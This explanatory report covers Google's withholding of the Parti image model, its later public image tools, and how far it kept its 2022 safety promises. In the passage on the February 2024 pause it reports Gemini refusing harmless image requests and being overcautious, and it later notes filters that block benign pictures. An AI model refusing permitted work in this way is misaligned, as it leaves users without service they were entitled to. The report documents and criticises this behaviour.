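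The argument for withholding Parti is that a better model can make things worse even when a weaker one is already public. Stable Diffusion's developers acknowledged in its model card that it couldn't produce legible lettering and often drew faces badly. Parti's lettering had mistakes but was usually recognisable. Parti's size would not have completely prevented people from running it, because the 3-billion-parameter version scored nearly as well as the largest one on MS-COCO and its weights would have taken up only about 6 gigabytes.

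The release of Flux supports this argument. Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, when Stable Diffusion had been public for two years, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site were for deepfakes. If people had already had everything they needed, a new model should have made little difference. However, Flux could also be fine-tuned efficiently, and the researchers think this was the main cause of the growth. Like Flux, Parti would have offered better pictures, but not necessarily efficient fine-tuning.

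Withholding the weights probably prevented some misuse for perhaps a year or two, until open models caught up. The case that refusing hosted access also prevented harm is much weaker. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were already available to the public, and a filtered version of Parti would have given abusers little that they couldn't get more easily from Stable Diffusion.

By late 2026, anyone with suitable hardware can run image models well ahead of Parti, so any time Google gained by withholding it has run out. In August 2025, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters, the same number as Parti, and can draw whole paragraphs of readable text. In November 2025, Black Forest Labs released an open-weight version of FLUX.2, which can reproduce a person from a few reference photographs without fine-tuning.

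## When did Google offer image generation to the public, and did it keep its 2022 promises?

Google opened image generation to the general public in February 2024, about 19 months after it presented Parti, by adding the feature to its free chatbot, Bard. By then it had previewed two small demos and sold access to businesses. These services ran on Imagen, and Google never opened Parti itself. It kept its 2022 promises on filters and bias tests and partly kept several others. There is no public record of the framework for outside access that the Imagen team had hoped to explore.

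### From monsters to Nano Banana

On 2 November 2022, Google previewed two image demos for AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its experimental AI. City Dreamer drew imaginary cities and Wobble drew monsters, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022). People had to join a waiting list and couldn't log in until Google emailed them, as Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing* explains. Gizmodo called the uses "extremely limited". Neither demo was built to draw a lawyer, a bride or a politician, so Google avoided most of the problems that Yu and colleagues had described in the Parti paper.

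Google next turned to businesses, announcing Imagen in May 2023 for selected customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. The design company Canva and the social media company Snap built it into their products, Google writes in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*. Google also added image generation to Slides and to an experimental version of Search. It introduced Imagen 2 in December 2023 and brought it to Bard on 1 February 2024, in English and in most countries. On the same day, it released ImageFX, a separate tool for making pictures from prompts.

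Google released Imagen 3 in 2024 and Imagen 4 in May 2025. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana. The nickname began as a placeholder, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. Unlike Imagen, a separate diffusion model that Google connected to its chatbot, Nano Banana is a version of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It accepts pictures as well as text, so users can upload a photograph and ask for changes in ordinary language.

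Google has updated this line quickly, releasing Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 and a faster Lite version later that year. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* that Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026 and that the model was already working in Google Search's AI Mode that day. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google started moving its image editor, Google Pics, to the same model in mid-November. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which tracks Google's releases for developers, lists no newer image model up to 3 December.

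### The end of Imagen

Google started winding down Imagen on 24 March 2026, when it marked every Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 model on Vertex AI for retirement, according to invideo's *Google Imagen 4* (2026). An earlier version of Google's migration guide gave 24 June as the shutdown date, but in a notice of 15 June, copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google set the date for Imagen 4 at 17 August.

Google gives no reason for the change in its current guide, *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. The most likely reason is that it no longer wanted to maintain two sets of models that did much the same job. One customer had an app that let users mark the part of a picture to be edited. In a forum thread, *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, the customer complained that the suggested Gemini replacement didn't seem to support this.

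The move also removed a control over pictures of people. The Gemini image models don't support Imagen's personGeneration setting, and they allow pictures of people by default. In 2022, Yu and colleagues described Parti as unsuitable for generating people.

### Why Google changed course

Google previewed City Dreamer and Wobble, its first step toward offering image generation to the public, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT therefore can't explain that step, although many accounts of Google's AI strategy start with it. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which were already popular, are a more plausible influence, though Google had also said in the summer that it wanted to build products on its image models.

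ChatGPT probably sped up Google's release of image tools. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to new AI products, including tools for making images. In January 2023, the Times reported that Google planned more than 20 products, including an image studio, and wanted to speed up its internal review of whether new AI was fair and ethical. If the report was right, Google had decided to take more risk before it had published any evidence that its image models were less biased.

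Some evidence also suggests a commercial motive for the earlier caution. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because its reputation was at stake. He was talking about chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to images, because a sexual or racist image from Google would have drawn more press coverage than one from Midjourney.

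This motive doesn't contradict the stated reasons, since the same picture could hurt people and embarrass Google. Other commercial explanations are guesses. Parti would have been expensive to run, especially if Google had generated 16 pictures for every prompt and kept the best, as it did in its tests. Google may also have wanted to protect its technical lead, but it's hard to see why it would then publish such a detailed paper.

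The first demos limited testers to images of cities and monsters, which suggests that Google's stated concerns were sincere. A company that cared only about keeping its technology secret would have had no reason to set that limit. But Google never announced that it had met its own condition of "further safeguards", or said how it would judge whether it had. The most reasonable reading is that the concerns were real and that competition determined how long Google acted on them.

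Four researchers who worked on Imagen, Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, left Google and founded Ideogram, a startup that launched a public image generator in August 2023. They may have been frustrated that Google hadn't released their work, but researchers leave large companies for many reasons. Their departure does show a limit of withholding a model, because the people who know how to build another one can leave.

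### The February 2024 pause

The first big public test of Google's work on bias went badly. Within three weeks of the Bard launch, users found that the chatbot, newly renamed Gemini, drew Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Some users also complained that it refused to draw white people. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

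Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

Google had overcorrected for the problem its researchers described in 2022. Varying gender and race makes sense when users ask for many pictures of "a doctor", because the prompt specifies neither. But a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 narrows the plausible options considerably, even though it doesn't mention race. Google's fix improved the overall mix of people but made some individual pictures absurd.

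*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), by the Google researchers Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, discusses the underlying difficulty, which is that a short description leaves most of a scene unstated, so an image generator has to fill in the rest. Hutchinson and Baldridge also co-wrote the Parti paper. Their analysis of underspecification was conceptual and didn't offer a tested fix, but it was a good account of the problem and was available to the product team more than a year before the launch.

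On 28 August 2024, six months after the pause, Google announced that the Gemini app would again generate pictures of people, using Imagen 3. Paying subscribers using English got the feature first. Google said it had improved the product and its tests, and that Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. The long delay suggests that the fault was harder to fix than a bad setting.

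### The promises one by one

| What Google undertook in 2022 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filter prompts and outputs | Kept |
| Develop tests for social and cultural bias | Kept |
| Measure the models' biases | Partly kept |
| Recalibrate the models | Partly kept |
| Work with artists | Partly kept |
| Build products on both models | Partly kept |
| Explore a framework for outside access | Not traceable |

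These ratings count Google's work on its later models. There is no public sign that Google did any of the work for Parti itself.

**Filters.** When Google launched Imagen 2 in Bard, it described safeguards against violent, offensive and sexual pictures, and filters to avoid generating named people. The sample code in its migration guide for developers handles both blocked prompts and pictures removed after generation, which shows that Google checks at both stages.

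How well the filters work is less clear. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that they had blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle, and another that they made the model useless for swimwear advertising. The filters can also be too lax. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in December 2025 that Nano Banana Pro had produced pictures supporting all 30 false claims that NewsGuard tested. Neither source measures how often the filters fail, but Google evidently hasn't solved the problem of fakes that Yu and colleagues raised.

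**Bias tests.** In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), Hao and colleagues at Google show how to quantify three things a developer might measure: whether pictures are harmful, whether they represent groups fairly, and whether the filters work equally well for different groups. The third matters because a filter that is more likely to block harmless pictures of one group would add a new bias while removing bad content.

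Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) built *ViSAGe*, a test of visual stereotypes covering 135 nationalities. They found that stereotypical attributes were about three times as likely as other attributes to appear in pictures of the group concerned. One of the team, Remi Denton, also co-wrote the Imagen paper. But the study measured bias in Stable Diffusion, another developer's model.

**Bias measurements.** Google has published much less about its own models. The report *Imagen 3* (2024), by Google's Imagen 3 Team, includes "responsibility evaluations" and discusses representation, which is an advance on the informal tests of 2022. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, has scores for 16 capabilities, from editing charts to rendering text, but none for how the model depicts different groups of people. The card for Nano Banana 2, Google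 DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), also has no such scores. On its product page for that model, Google DeepMind writes that it runs tests on "representation", but it gives no results.

Google collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people to compare Imagen 3 with its rivals on quality, so it has the means to measure stereotypes too. It would have fully kept its 2022 promise if it had published stereotype ratings on a similar scale with each new model.

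Tuning Gemini to show a range of people fits Google's promise of recalibration well. Google therefore kept that promise, but the first public version failed. Stereotyping hasn't gone away either. In December 2025, the Guardian reported on a researcher who had repeatedly asked Nano Banana Pro for an image of a volunteer helping children in Africa. It nearly always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. This was only one prompt, chosen because it invites a stereotype, but Google's researchers had worried about this kind of result.

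**Artists.** In 2024, Google worked with four artists on Infinite Wonderland, a project that used models adapted to each artist's style to illustrate *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This fits, on a small scale, the promise to adapt the technology to artists' work. In April 2024, a photographer and three cartoonists sued Google, alleging that it had used their pictures without permission to train Imagen. They pointed to the LAION-400M dataset, which Google had also used to train Parti.

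Google built many services on Imagen and its successors, but it has not publicly linked any service to Parti's weights. If the promise meant products based on both models, Google kept it only for Imagen.

**Outside access.** No published framework matches the one Saharia and colleagues had in mind. Google instead began selling hosted access, which lets outsiders test what its models generate. Google itself used public services to run most of the rival models in its Imagen 3 comparison. But customers can't inspect the training data, and Google can retire a model before anyone has finished studying it, as it did with Imagen.

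### From visible marks to SynthID

In 2022, Google called the visible watermark on its sample pictures an initial step. It followed up in August 2023 with SynthID, a hidden watermark for Imagen customers on Vertex AI. SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trained together. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other looks for those changes. Google designed the mark to survive common edits such as compression, colour changes and cropping, which can remove a logo in the corner.

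At first, Google promised the SynthID watermark only for images from its consumer products, and Imagen's developer interface included a watermark setting. The Gemini image models have no such setting and always add SynthID. According to Google's *Nano Banana 2*, the company has also combined SynthID with C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how a file was made.

SynthID is close to the imperceptible watermark that Yu and colleagues had suggested. It helps people recognise pictures from Google's tools, but a picture without the mark could still be AI-generated, because many generators don't use SynthID.

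### Open weights and Parti's technical legacy

Google has not published the weights of Parti, Imagen or the Nano Banana models, and it offers the image models behind its products only through hosted services. It does publish weights for Gemma, its family of open language models, which is the only entry under "Open models" in the menu on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page. That menu wouldn't include every small research model, so it doesn't rule out a minor release.

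Parti's ideas survived inside Google. In the first Gemini technical report, published in December 2023, Google wrote that the models could produce images directly from discrete image tokens, and cited Parti and OpenAI's original DALL-E as earlier work. Bard couldn't generate images at the time. When Google added that feature in February 2024, it used Imagen 2, so the public didn't see Gemini's own image generation until later.

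The Nano Banana models seem to return to Parti's approach, because the same system handles language and generates pictures. The model card for Nano Banana 2 lists its image output in tokens. But Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card how those tokens become a picture, and the system may use a diffusion model for part of the work. Parti probably influenced the current models, but outsiders can't tell how much.

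Google's later models also have some of Parti's weaknesses. In a test that asked for one to ten objects, Imagen 3 drew the right number only 58.6% of the time, the best score of the six models compared. Nano Banana 2 still has trouble with small lettering and sometimes confuses left and right.
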